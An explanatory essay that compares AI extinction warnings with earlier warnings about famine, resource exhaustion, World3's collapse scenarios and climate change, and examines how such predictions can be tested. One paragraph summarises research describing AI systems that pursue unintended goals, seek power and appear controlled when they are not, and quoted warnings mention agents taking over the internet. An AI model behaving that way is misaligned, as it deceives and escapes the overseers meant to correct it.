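# AI extinction warnings compared with past warnings of nuclear war, environmental disaster and overpopulation

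## What is being compared, and how can a warning of doom be judged?

An AI extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans, usually with a call for action. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) traces the underlying worry to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later, Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies have also issued warnings. Scientists have warned of the end of civilisation before, and people often respond to the AI warnings by comparing them with earlier ones, but they don't all choose the same ones.

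In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, likens fear of AI to the overpopulation scare of the 1970s. He has two books in mind: *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model called World3 to study where growth would lead. In Recht's view, both books extend an exponential curve until disaster follows, and AI researchers around San Francisco reason the same way: machine intelligence grows exponentially, and if that continues, everyone dies. He also complains that forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, draw on talks with engineers and speeches by executives, so he reads them as the industry's plans. This second complaint is hard to reconcile with the first, since nobody was trying to bring about the famine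 Ehrlich predicted. If the AI forecasts are plans backed by trillions of dollars, that is a reason to expect more of them to come true.

On the other side, the historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, likens today's AI sceptics to the people who dismissed Al Gore's 2006 film on global warming. Those people first denied the warming, then the human cause, then the harm, and finally said that a remedy would cost too much. Bregman argues that AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, from "it cannot reason" to "no serious business uses it" to "it is a bubble". His main evidence is the research group METR's measurement of the longest coding task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. But a reader could accept Bregman's comparison and still think extinction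 far-fetched, because most of what he fears falls short of it. He worries about engineered viruses, hacked power grids and, above all, a few owners of AI who no longer need anyone else's labour or votes.

People who take AI extinction warnings seriously and people who dismiss them both cite climate change. Bill McKibben, who published an early book on global warming in 1989, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that after the failure to heed the first climate warnings, it would be smart to think AI through in time. *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* (Toggweiler, 2026), from Switzerland, draws the same lesson, and The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) also pairs the two threats. But *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, from the partisan American newsletter The Dossier, treats the climate record as a reason for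 disbelief. Each side could be right about its own point, because McKibben is referring to the slow response to climate warnings and the newsletter to deadlines that, by its account, passed without disaster.

### The content of the AI warnings

The best-known AI extinction warning, dated 30 May 2023, reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The people giving the warning made the comparison with nuclear war themselves, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also called for the kind of conversations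 that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

Hendrycks told O'Brien that he kept the text short to win the support of scientists who might disagree about the most likely dangers and the best ways to prevent them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement came with a preamble more than twice its length, in which the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The drawback of such a short statement is that the signatories committed themselves only to a ranking of priorities, which no later event could easily show to be wrong.

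*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is one paper that explains the reasoning behind warnings of extinction from AI. The root problem, usually called misalignment, is that systems more capable than people might pursue goals their makers or users did not intend. Developers train a system towards a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may push that stand-in to an extreme they never meant. Its goals may also drift as its surroundings change. The system may seek power, because power helps with many different goals, and it may appear to be under control when it is not. The paper counts such "rogue AIs" as one of four sources of catastrophe. The other three are malicious use, races between companies or armies, and accidents inside organisations, which do not require a machine with unwanted goals.

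Three earlier bodies of warnings supply most of the comparisons:

- Ehrlich and others warned from the late 1960s that a growing population would run out of food and raw materials.
- Researchers have warned for 75 years, by Toggweiler's count, that human activity is changing the climate, chiefly through the burning of coal, oil and gas.
- Scientists and political thinkers have warned since 1945 that a nuclear war would come, or that it could destroy civilisation if it did.

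These cases are famous and may not be typical. The European Environment Agency published more than thirty case histories of early warnings about technologies in two reports, in 2001 and 2013. Maynard (2026) applies these histories to AI in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, and says that people missed some of the warnings, heeded others and overstated others.

### The parts of a warning

A warning of doom can make several claims: a mechanism (how the harm would come about), a severity, a date, a probability, a condition ("unless we act") and a proposed remedy. Warners often leave some of these out. The table breaks the 2023 statement and two warnings from September 2026 into these parts. One warning is from Amodei, as Veiga reports it. The other is from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month. Coxon's entry combines the accounts in Veiga and in Kanchwala (2026),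 *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

| Part | 2023 statement | Amodei | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | None given | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | Companies race to self-improving superintelligence |
| Severity | Extinction | Loss of control over the internet | Extinction |
| Date | None | Six months to a year | "By the end of the decade", or within ten years |
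| Probability | None | "Might" | 10% within ten years |
| Condition | Implied: people can reduce the risk | Unless companies spend more time on safeguards | Implied by the call for coordination |
| Remedy | A global priority, no measures named | A slower pace, with a plan for companies and governments | More coordination across the industry |

Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so a warning can be right on one and wrong on another. Suppose an engineer warns that rust will bring down a bridge within five years and urges the city to close it. In the sixth year the bridge still stands, but inspectors find the cables rusted halfway through. The engineer was right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. Whether closing the bridge was good advice is a separate question that depends on the traffic, the detour and the price of new cables.

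The remedy is the easiest part of a warning to separate from the rest. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon does not tell people what to do. Hinton made a similar admission, reported by Fortune (2023), when he said that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". The lack of a remedy is a fair criticism of a warning as a guide to action, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, just as a person who smells gas may be right about the leak without knowing where the valve is.

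Dates cause more trouble, because a warner can give one up after it passes and keep the rest of the warning. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023) reports that Ehrlich, at 90, still held that only his dates were wrong. The article asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, by what date he would admit he was wrong if doom had not come. Anyone who predicts catastrophe ought to have an answer, but for Yudkowsky's central claim it cannot be a calendar year. He wrote about what follows from *building* a superhumanly smart AI, so years in which nobody has built one do not test the claim. The article also quotes his looser remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. That remark implies a date, around 2027 or 2028, but "a fair chance" is so vague that either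 outcome would fit.

A warning that states a probability is better than a vague one, but it is still hard to check. Coxon puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, while a sceptic might put it at 0.1%. The chance of humanity being alive in 2036 is then 90% by Coxon's estimate and 99.9% by the sceptic's. If humanity does survive, a listener who first found the two estimates equally credible should give Coxon's about 47% and the sceptic's about 53%. Ten years of survival would barely change her view, and nobody would be left to check the estimates if humanity died out.

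Splitting an estimate of extinction risk into steps lets people learn something from events short of extinction. One person might reach 10% from a 50% chance that AI systems escape human control and a 20% chance that everyone then dies. Another might reach it from 12.5% and 80%. Their totals match, but an escape that humanity survived would surprise only the second person.

The Ethics Centre compares AI misalignment with climate change and rates misalignment as the less understood risk, with a disputed mechanism and a more uncertain probability. But it also rates the possible outcome as worse and suggests it may arrive sooner. Simply calling one threat "bigger" would hide these differences.

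### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Writers on doom readily shift between three levels of severity. A catastrophe is mass death, such as the Black Death, which killed 200 million people by an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. A collapse is the breakdown of organised society. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes a British prime minister who warned of this after the First World War, saying that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war. Extinction is the death of every human.

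These levels differ greatly. An event that killed 99% of the eight billion people now alive would be by far the worst in history, but it would leave 80 million survivors. Evidence that something could cause a catastrophe is therefore not evidence that it could cause extinction. Writers on AI also speak of existential risk, which is broader than extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia that people survive.

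### Conditions, scenarios and tests

A conditional warning is a claim that something will happen unless people change course. Amodei warns, for example, that agents might take over the internet unless companies put more time into safeguards. A flat prediction has no such condition. Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. If the disaster doesn't happen, a flat prediction is wrong, but a conditional warning can't be judged without knowing whether people changed course.

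A scenario is a model run under stated assumptions, which the modeller need not expect to hold. A climate modeller might calculate the warming that would follow if emissions doubled by some year. If emissions then stay level and the warming is smaller, the run has not been proved wrong, because the emissions it assumed did not occur. The same is true of a World3 run that assumes growth will continue as before. Recht calls the output of such models forecasts, and many readers took it that way. To judge whether the modellers invited that reading, one has to check what they wrote in each case.

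A retrospective test compares a projection with what happened after it was published. For example, it might compare a temperature curve published in 1980 with the temperatures measured since. The test uses only later data because a modeller can adjust a model until it reproduces the past, so a good fit to years already known proves little. Testing a scenario takes two steps. The first is to check whether its assumptions came true, and the second is to check whether the model got the result right, given what people actually emitted or built.

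A conditional warning can look false afterwards because it led people to prevent what it described. The American sociologist Robert Merton described such "self-defeating predictions" in a 1936 article. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, for example, warnings of mass starvation helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. Merton later named the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. The Dossier alleges that this is happening with AI and jobs, arguing that employers hire fewer young people because they have heard that AI will replace them.

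The Dossier also raises the obvious objection to Merton's idea, which is that nothing could ever count against alarmists if they can say they were right when the harm comes and that the alarm prevented it when it does not. But the claim that an alarm prevented harm is a historical one, and the person who makes it needs to support it with evidence. In the food example, that person would need to show that the warnings influenced plant breeders and their funders, who may have had other motives or may have started earlier, and that harvests would have fallen short without the new crops. Nobody can observe what harvests would have been without those crops, but a scenario is useful here because a modeller can run the same model with and without them. A warner whose advice nobody followed cannot use this defence at all.

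## Why did the predicted famines and shortages not come?

In 1965 and 1966 harvests failed in India and several other poor countries. The world's population grew by about 70 million in 1966 while food production did not grow, so food per person fell by 2%, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, gave these figures as evidence that the world was running out of food. He and other writers of the time said when the catastrophe would come, so their warnings are easier to check than most.

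### What Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted

The brothers William and Paul Paddock, a plant scientist and a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that populations in poor countries were growing fast while farming there stagnated, and that several of these countries would be in a food crisis by 1975. In their view, the hungry countries could not pay for all the imports they needed, and wheat was the only crop that mattered for relief. Four countries had much wheat to spare, but only the United States regularly gave it away, and even the United States could not grow enough for everyone. The Paddocks therefore wanted it to sort countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and to send nothing to those the brothers considered beyond saving, including India and Egypt. Ehrlich praised their book.

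Ehrlich's best-known sentences are in his prologue, where he predicted without qualification that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes anyone started. He added that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Thirty pages later he was less sure. He wrote that the present misery would last another two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were right. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that governments should plan as if they were correct.

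Readers at first ignored the book, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but by February 1970 it was in its twelfth printing. Later editions moved the predicted famines to the 1970s and 1980s. The 1971 revision had about 30% new material, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb*. It also dropped Ehrlich's 1968 remark that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever". India's harvests had improved sharply by the time of the revision.

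Ehrlich is also often credited with saying that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. He was quoting Raymond Ewell, whom he cited as an expert, and he clearly agreed with him. But Ewell's claim was narrower than it looks out of context, because he thought India might be able to feed that many more people by 1990 and certainly could by 2000.

Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios, which he called "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a war with China over Thailand leaves more than 100 million Americans dead from fallout. In another, a decade of famine ends in a nuclear war that wipes out humanity. In the third, which he offered as the cheerful one, perhaps half a billion people starve to death before 1985. He then challenged readers to write a more hopeful scenario, and said his three described the kinds of disasters that *would* occur. A reader could fairly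 take half a billion deaths as his best case, but hunger alone does not end the human race in any of the scenarios.

### What happened to food and deaths

The United Nations keeps no official count of deaths from hunger, and starving people often die of disease first, as Ehrlich pointed out. Historians' estimates for single famines vary widely. The worst famines of the period were in Bangladesh in 1974, Cambodia in the late 1970s and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, and estimates for each mostly range from several hundred thousand deaths to about two million. Their combined death toll is a few per cent of the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean.

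The global death rate can be used to test the prediction however famine is defined. If 200 million people had starved during the 1970s, when the world's population was about four billion, the death rate would have been about 5 per 1,000 higher in each year of the decade. It actually fell, from about 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to about 10 in 1985–90. Counting errors could not have hidden a rise as large as Ehrlich expected.

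Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in an American libertarian magazine, sets his predictions against the longer record:

| Measure | Around 1968 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 12 | 8 (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years (2023) |
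| Share of people undernourished | 37% (1969–71) | 8.2% (2024) |

Daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The table slightly overstates the fall in undernourishment, because the 37% is for developing countries and the 8.2%, a UN figure, is for the whole world. Those figures are also shares, and 8.2% of today's population is still more than 650 million people. But every measure has clearly moved in the opposite direction to the one Ehrlich predicted.

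### The error about harvests

Ehrlich estimated that the population was doubling every 37 years, or growing by about 1.9% a year. If harvests had stayed level, food per person would have fallen by 17% in ten years and by half in 37. If harvests had grown by 2.5% a year, food per person would have risen by 6% in ten years with the same population growth. The famine forecast therefore depended on a small difference between two growth rates, and Ehrlich had very little evidence about how fast harvests would grow.

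His evidence was that food per person fell in the bad years of 1965 and 1966, along with a slower decline that he dated to about 1958. The 1967 harvest was good almost everywhere, which he attributed largely to the weather. He also cited the forecaster Louis Bean, who gave odds of two to one that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. India harvested about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71.

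What people later called the Green Revolution averted the predicted famines. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with plenty of fertiliser its head of grain gets so heavy that the plant falls over before harvest. The American scientist Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico bred short-stemmed wheat that stayed upright and put more of its growth into grain. Breeders at a research institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice. With fertiliser and irrigation, the new plants could double a field's yield or more.

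Ehrlich knew about these crops, though critics sometimes write as if he didn't. He called them the programme with the highest potential for reducing the coming famines, and he reported that farmers had planted 16 million acres with new varieties in the 1967–68 season. He also gave figures that showed how much yields could rise. Poor countries harvested 1,000 to 1,500 pounds of rice per acre, while the United States, Japan and Italy harvested 4,000 to 6,000. But he listed reasons for doubt, some of them good. The new plants needed irrigated land, and farmers needed credit to buy fertiliser. One disease might destroy a variety sown over a whole region, as William Paddock had warned. Ehrlich concluded that it would be wise to keep assuming the worse estimates until the new crops had proved successful.

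This assumption is defensible as a rule for planning, because a government that stores grain for a famine that never comes loses little. But Ehrlich's prologue presented it as a fact about the future, and it was mistaken as a forecast.

### The error about births

Ehrlich also missed the fall in the birth rate. In the late 1960s, women around the world had nearly five children each on average. They now have between two and two and a half, and Reason notes that in more than half of all countries the figure is below the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, a post published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion before Ehrlich's death, points out that he was writing almost exactly at the peak of population growth, which has since dropped by more than half.

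Ehrlich also knew that birth rates could fall. He explained the "demographic transition", the shift to small families that had come with industry in Europe, North America and Japan. As a country grows richer, children become less useful as farm labour and as support in old age, and they cost more to raise. But he thought it would be "foolish in the extreme" to count on the same happening across Asia, Africa and Latin America. He likened people who took heart from falling birth rates to someone who sees a slightly milder day in December as a sign of spring. As evidence, he cited the state of family planning programmes. After eight years of active work, the Indian district of Kaira had a birth rate above the national average. Another Indian team, responsible for 59,000 people, had performed 47 vasectomies and fitted 27 contraceptive coils in ten months.

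Noahpinion attributes the later fall in birth rates to people moving to cities, girls staying longer at school, and new contraceptives that let couples have the number of children they wanted. Governments helped by making contraception easier to get. Compulsion seems to have mattered less than Ehrlich expected, since China's birth rate had fallen steeply before the one-child policy began.

The two errors mattered at different times. Population grew from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to nearly 4.5 billion in 1980, almost exactly the rate Ehrlich had assumed, so his error in that decade was about harvests. The change in family size made a difference later. If the population had kept doubling every 37 years, there would now be about 10.4 billion people instead of 8.3 billion.

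A rough calculation shows how much each error matters in the long run. The world has 2.4 times as many people as in 1968, and each gets a third more calories, so the food supply must have grown a little more than threefold. If families had not become smaller, today's supply would be shared among 10.4 billion people, and each would still have slightly more than people had in 1968. Larger harvests were therefore enough to prevent a decline, and smaller families account for most of the improvement. If families had become smaller but harvests had stayed at their 1968 total, people today would have about 42% of the food per head that people had then.

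### What he got right, and how he defended himself

Ehrlich was close on population totals. A doubling time of 37 years from 1968 implied seven billion people in 2005, and the world reached that number around 2011. He saw that growth would continue for decades even if families shrank, because some 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and had yet to have children. He was also right that better crops can only delay shortages if a population never stops growing. Borlaug agreed, and when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 he called the Green Revolution a temporary success that gave humanity a breathing space.

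In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) defended the 1968 book, which Anne Ehrlich had co-written without credit. They argued that it had drawn attention to the role of population in environmental problems, and that its basic message had become even more important. They conceded that the book's scenarios had been a tactical mistake and well off in their timing, but they thought its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic.

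In the same year Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That total covers about forty years, whereas his prediction covered ten, and it averages 5 to 7.5 million deaths a year. Ehrlich had started from an estimate of 3.5 million deaths a year in 1968, which he called a mere handful compared with what was coming. His later figure is about one and a half to two times as high, but the world's population had almost doubled in the meantime. Even if the later figure is correct, it is evidence that existing hunger continued rather than that the new disaster he predicted occurred.

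Borlaug began his work in Mexico in the 1940s, and the new wheat was already in Indian fields when Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*, so the book cannot also be defended on the grounds that it averted the famines of the 1970s. As Noahpinion puts it, the scientists who bred the crops did not need Ehrlich to tell them that a growing population would be hard to feed. Their own worry about hunger drove their work, so earlier concern did help to prevent it. Ehrlich's 1968 prediction mistakenly left out the people who were already acting on that concern.

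Reason's obituary of Ehrlich is harsher. It calls him "never right but never in doubt" and a reverse Cassandra, a prophet whom people believed although he was wrong. He was wrong about famine, but "never right" goes too far, given his record on population totals. The obituary relies partly on failed predictions about vanishing species that other scientists made. It also criticizes him for endorsing *The Limits to Growth*, which it describes as projecting imminent economic collapse. The dates in that book show that this description is wrong.

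### The bet on metals

The argument over population was also about raw materials, and here Ehrlich agreed to a test in advance. The economist Julian Simon held that human ingenuity would keep materials plentiful however many people there were. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each at 1980 prices, or $1,000 in total. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

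In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, the amount by which the $1,000 basket of metals had fallen in value since 1980, after adjusting for inflation. This was a fall of 57.6%, which left the basket worth $423.93 in 1980 dollars. The world's population had meanwhile grown by more than 800 million, so the result looked like a clear win for Simon's theory.

However, one decade and five metals make a small sample, and metal prices depend on recessions, wars, speculation and cartels as well as scarcity. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international body that had been propping it up ran out of money. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, asked who would have won if the two men had made the same bet in other years. Using American government price data from 1900 to 2008, they simulated buying an equal dollar amount of each metal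 in every starting year and tracked the basket's inflation-adjusted price.

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in the data | 99 | 84 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Some accounts say he would have won 61.2% of the ten-year periods. That figure comes from the 2009 working paper version of *Luck or Skill?*, which covered 98 periods. The later version added one more year of data, which gave Ehrlich one more win.

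These percentages show that Simon was lucky in his decade, but they are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they seem. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine of their years, so one long boom or slump decides many of the 99 bets. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite used ten separate decades, and Simon won five of them by large margins and also won over the whole century. Ehrlich's average gain, a real price rise of 12.8% over ten years, is about 1.2% a year, which is slower than incomes have usually grown. Ehrlich could therefore have won the bet in most decades without the world running short of anything.

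Economists have since doubted whether the bet could settle the argument. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, replied to Kiel and colleagues that prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others. If every resource were running down together, their relative prices might hardly move. Lawn concluded that neither man had shown skill and that Simon had been lucky. *Better lucky than good*, a later paper, treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold metals he did not own and would gain if their prices fell. On that view, the choice of metals, amounts and dates deserves the same scrutiny as in any investment. The paper also shows that the stakes were uneven, because Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

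### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. Its reputation for failed predictions rests largely on a table of mineral reserves, which was meant to show how quickly growing use would exhaust even a much larger supply. The known reserves of copper, for example, would have lasted 36 years at the current rate of use, but only 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year. Five times those reserves would have lasted 48 years at the same growth rate. The formula is *T* = ln(1 + *rs*)/*r*, where *T* is the number of years the reserves last, *s* is the number of years they would last at constant use and *r* is the annual growth rate. Critics quote the 21 years as a prediction that copper would run out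 in the early 1990s, but the figure covers only the reserves known at the time, and mining companies go on finding new reserves as they use up the old ones.

The book's main argument came from World3, a computer model that tracks population, industrial output, food, pollution and remaining nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. At each step, the model calculates how each of these affects the others. Population and industry tend to grow exponentially, because more people have more children and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Other effects slow this growth. For example, pollution harms crops and health, and food shortages raise the death rate. Many of these effects are delayed, so population and industry can grow beyond what the planet can support before growth slows.

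The worst outcome in the World3 model depends on how much of its capital industry must use to obtain raw materials. The share is 5% at first, then rises to 10% when half the original stock remains, 20% when 40% remains, and 50% when 30% remains. Suppose, in round numbers, that industry has 100 units of capital and that 7 wear out each year. Suppose also that the capital not used for extraction produces a third of its own value each year, and that society reinvests a third of this output. When extraction uses 5% of capital, reinvestment is about 10.6 units, which more than replaces the 7 lost, so industry grows. When extraction uses half, reinvestment is only about 5.6 units and industry shrinks. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, food runs short, and deaths rise.

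In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in the way the world has worked so far, this decline comes in the twenty-first century. When the modellers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead, and when they assumed firm limits on births and industrial growth, there was no collapse. So it is inaccurate to say, as Recht does, that the book simply extends an exponential curve until disaster follows. Economists made the better objection that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce in a real economy, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or switch to something else.

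It is harder to say whether the runs were forecasts. The modellers wrote that their graphs showed only how the system tended to behave and were not exact predictions for any particular year. They also wrote that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072, and that the most probable result was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Readers who took this conditional warning for a forecast ignored the condition, but they did not invent the claim about what was likely.

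Several researchers have compared the scenarios with later data. The Australian physicist Graham Turner, in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), found that data for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than the runs with better technology or a stable population. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) with newer data and a later version of the model. Two other runs now matched the data best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. In both, growth in food and industrial output stops within a decade or two of 2020.

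A good match between World3 and the data up to 2020 is weak evidence about what comes next. Herrington reported that the differences between the model's scenarios were often still small at that point and grow much larger afterwards. Any model in which population and output rise until about 2020 would also have matched the data, including one in which they keep rising. The data so far support World3's account of growth, which few people doubted, but it is too early to test its account of collapse.

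In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings, such as how long factories last and how slowly pollution takes effect, until its output matched the historical record as closely as possible. The adjusted model still collapses, though most of the peaks are somewhat higher and come a few years later, so the collapse does not depend on the exact settings of 1972. But the model was fitted to years already known, so the match is not a retrospective test. The collapse still follows from the model's structure, mainly from the assumption that resources become ruinously expensive to extract, which metal prices over the past century do not clearly support.

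## How accurate were the early projections of global warming?

Projections of global warming are easier to judge than World3's account of collapse because they can be compared with decades of later measurements. Scientists at universities, government laboratories and even the oil company Exxon have made such projections since the 1970s.

A projection of global warming combines a physical model with a guess about how much carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases people will emit. The modeller also assumes how much of these gases will stay in the air, where they absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m². The effect is logarithmic, so a 50% rise, such as from 280 to 420 parts per million, adds 3.7 × log₂(1.5),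 or about 2.2 W/m². The physical model then calculates how much the surface warms in response, which depends on how much heat the oceans absorb and on feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds.

A fair test has to separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions.

### Seventeen projections and two tests

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, looked for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found eleven papers with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The resulting 17 projections, published from 1970 to 2001, form the study's main count. The team scored the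 IPCC's 2007 report separately because ten years of later data were too few to judge it well.

Each projection was compared only with temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 or the end of the model run. The temperature test checked whether the world had warmed as fast as projected. The forcing test checked whether it had warmed as much as projected for each unit of forcing, which removes most of the effect of a wrong guess about emissions. A projection passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

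Ten of the 17 passed the temperature test, 14 passed the forcing test, and nine passed both. The other eight were:

| Projection | Temperature test | Forcing test | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Passed | Too much warming | Ignored the delay caused by the oceans |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too little warming | Too little warming | Errors in the physics |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too much warming | Passed | Forcing on the high side |
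| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | Too much warming | Passed | Forcing on the high side |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 2a | Too little warming | Passed | Forcing mismatch |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | Too much warming | Passed | Forcing rose 97% too fast |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | Too much warming | Passed | Forcing rose 27% too fast |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | Too little warming | Too much warming | Forcing stopped rising after 2000 |

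Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, explains two of the failures in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Rasool and Schneider's model left out both the upper atmosphere's adjustment to extra carbon dioxide and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider pointed this out himself in 1975, and his new calculation with Thompson in 1981 was far more accurate. Mitchell's projection got the temperature almost exactly right, partly by luck. His model was too sensitive, but he also underestimated the forcing by leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled.

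Several other models from the 1970s had the same pair of errors in a milder form, which affects how much credit the projections deserve for the higher pass rate. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 on both tests because allowing for forcing raised the scores of projections that had assumed too much of it but lowered those of the early models whose errors had cancelled out.

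The tests were also fairly easy to pass. The IPCC's 1990 projection passed the temperature test with a score of 0.63, meaning it missed the observed warming by more than a third. Estimates of the real forcing are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight pollution has reflected, and a projection can more easily match a wide range of possible values. Schmidt works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so he was partly evaluating his own institution's work, although the team published its data and code for others to check.

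Even so, the early projections have passed a harder test than World3 has. In 1970 the available records showed that the world had been cooling for about three decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers used physics to predict warming, and the world warmed at roughly the rate they gave.

The tests cover only the Earth's average surface temperature, not the damage a degree of warming does or the deadlines for disaster that some campaigners and politicians set.

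### Hansen's 1988 forecast

The most debated projection is one James Hansen of NASA published in 1988, the year he testified to the US Congress about global warming. He ran his model under three emissions scenarios. Scenario A assumed rapid growth, which he expected to eventually exceed actual emissions. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Scenario B fell between them, and he described it as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

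Scenario B failed the temperature test clearly. It projected about 54% more warming than the world experienced between 1988 and 2017. The forcing test uses this formula:

implied TCR = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR is the transient climate response, roughly the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

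Suppose, in round numbers, that the real forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre over the period and the temperature by 0.5°C. The implied TCR of the real world is then 3.7 × 0.5 / 1, or 1.85°C. In Scenario B, forcing rose 27% more, by 1.27 watts per square metre, and temperature rose 54% more, by 0.77°C, so the implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.77 / 1.27, or about 2.24°C. That is 21% higher than the real value, and the percentage would be the same whatever starting figures were used. Hausfather and colleagues found that the gap was within the uncertainties.

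Even if Hansen had known the future forcing, his best estimate would probably still have been about a fifth too warm, which suggests his physics was slightly off. But most of the overshoot came from his assumptions about the forcing, particularly from methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the refrigerants known as CFCs. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs to protect the ozone layer.

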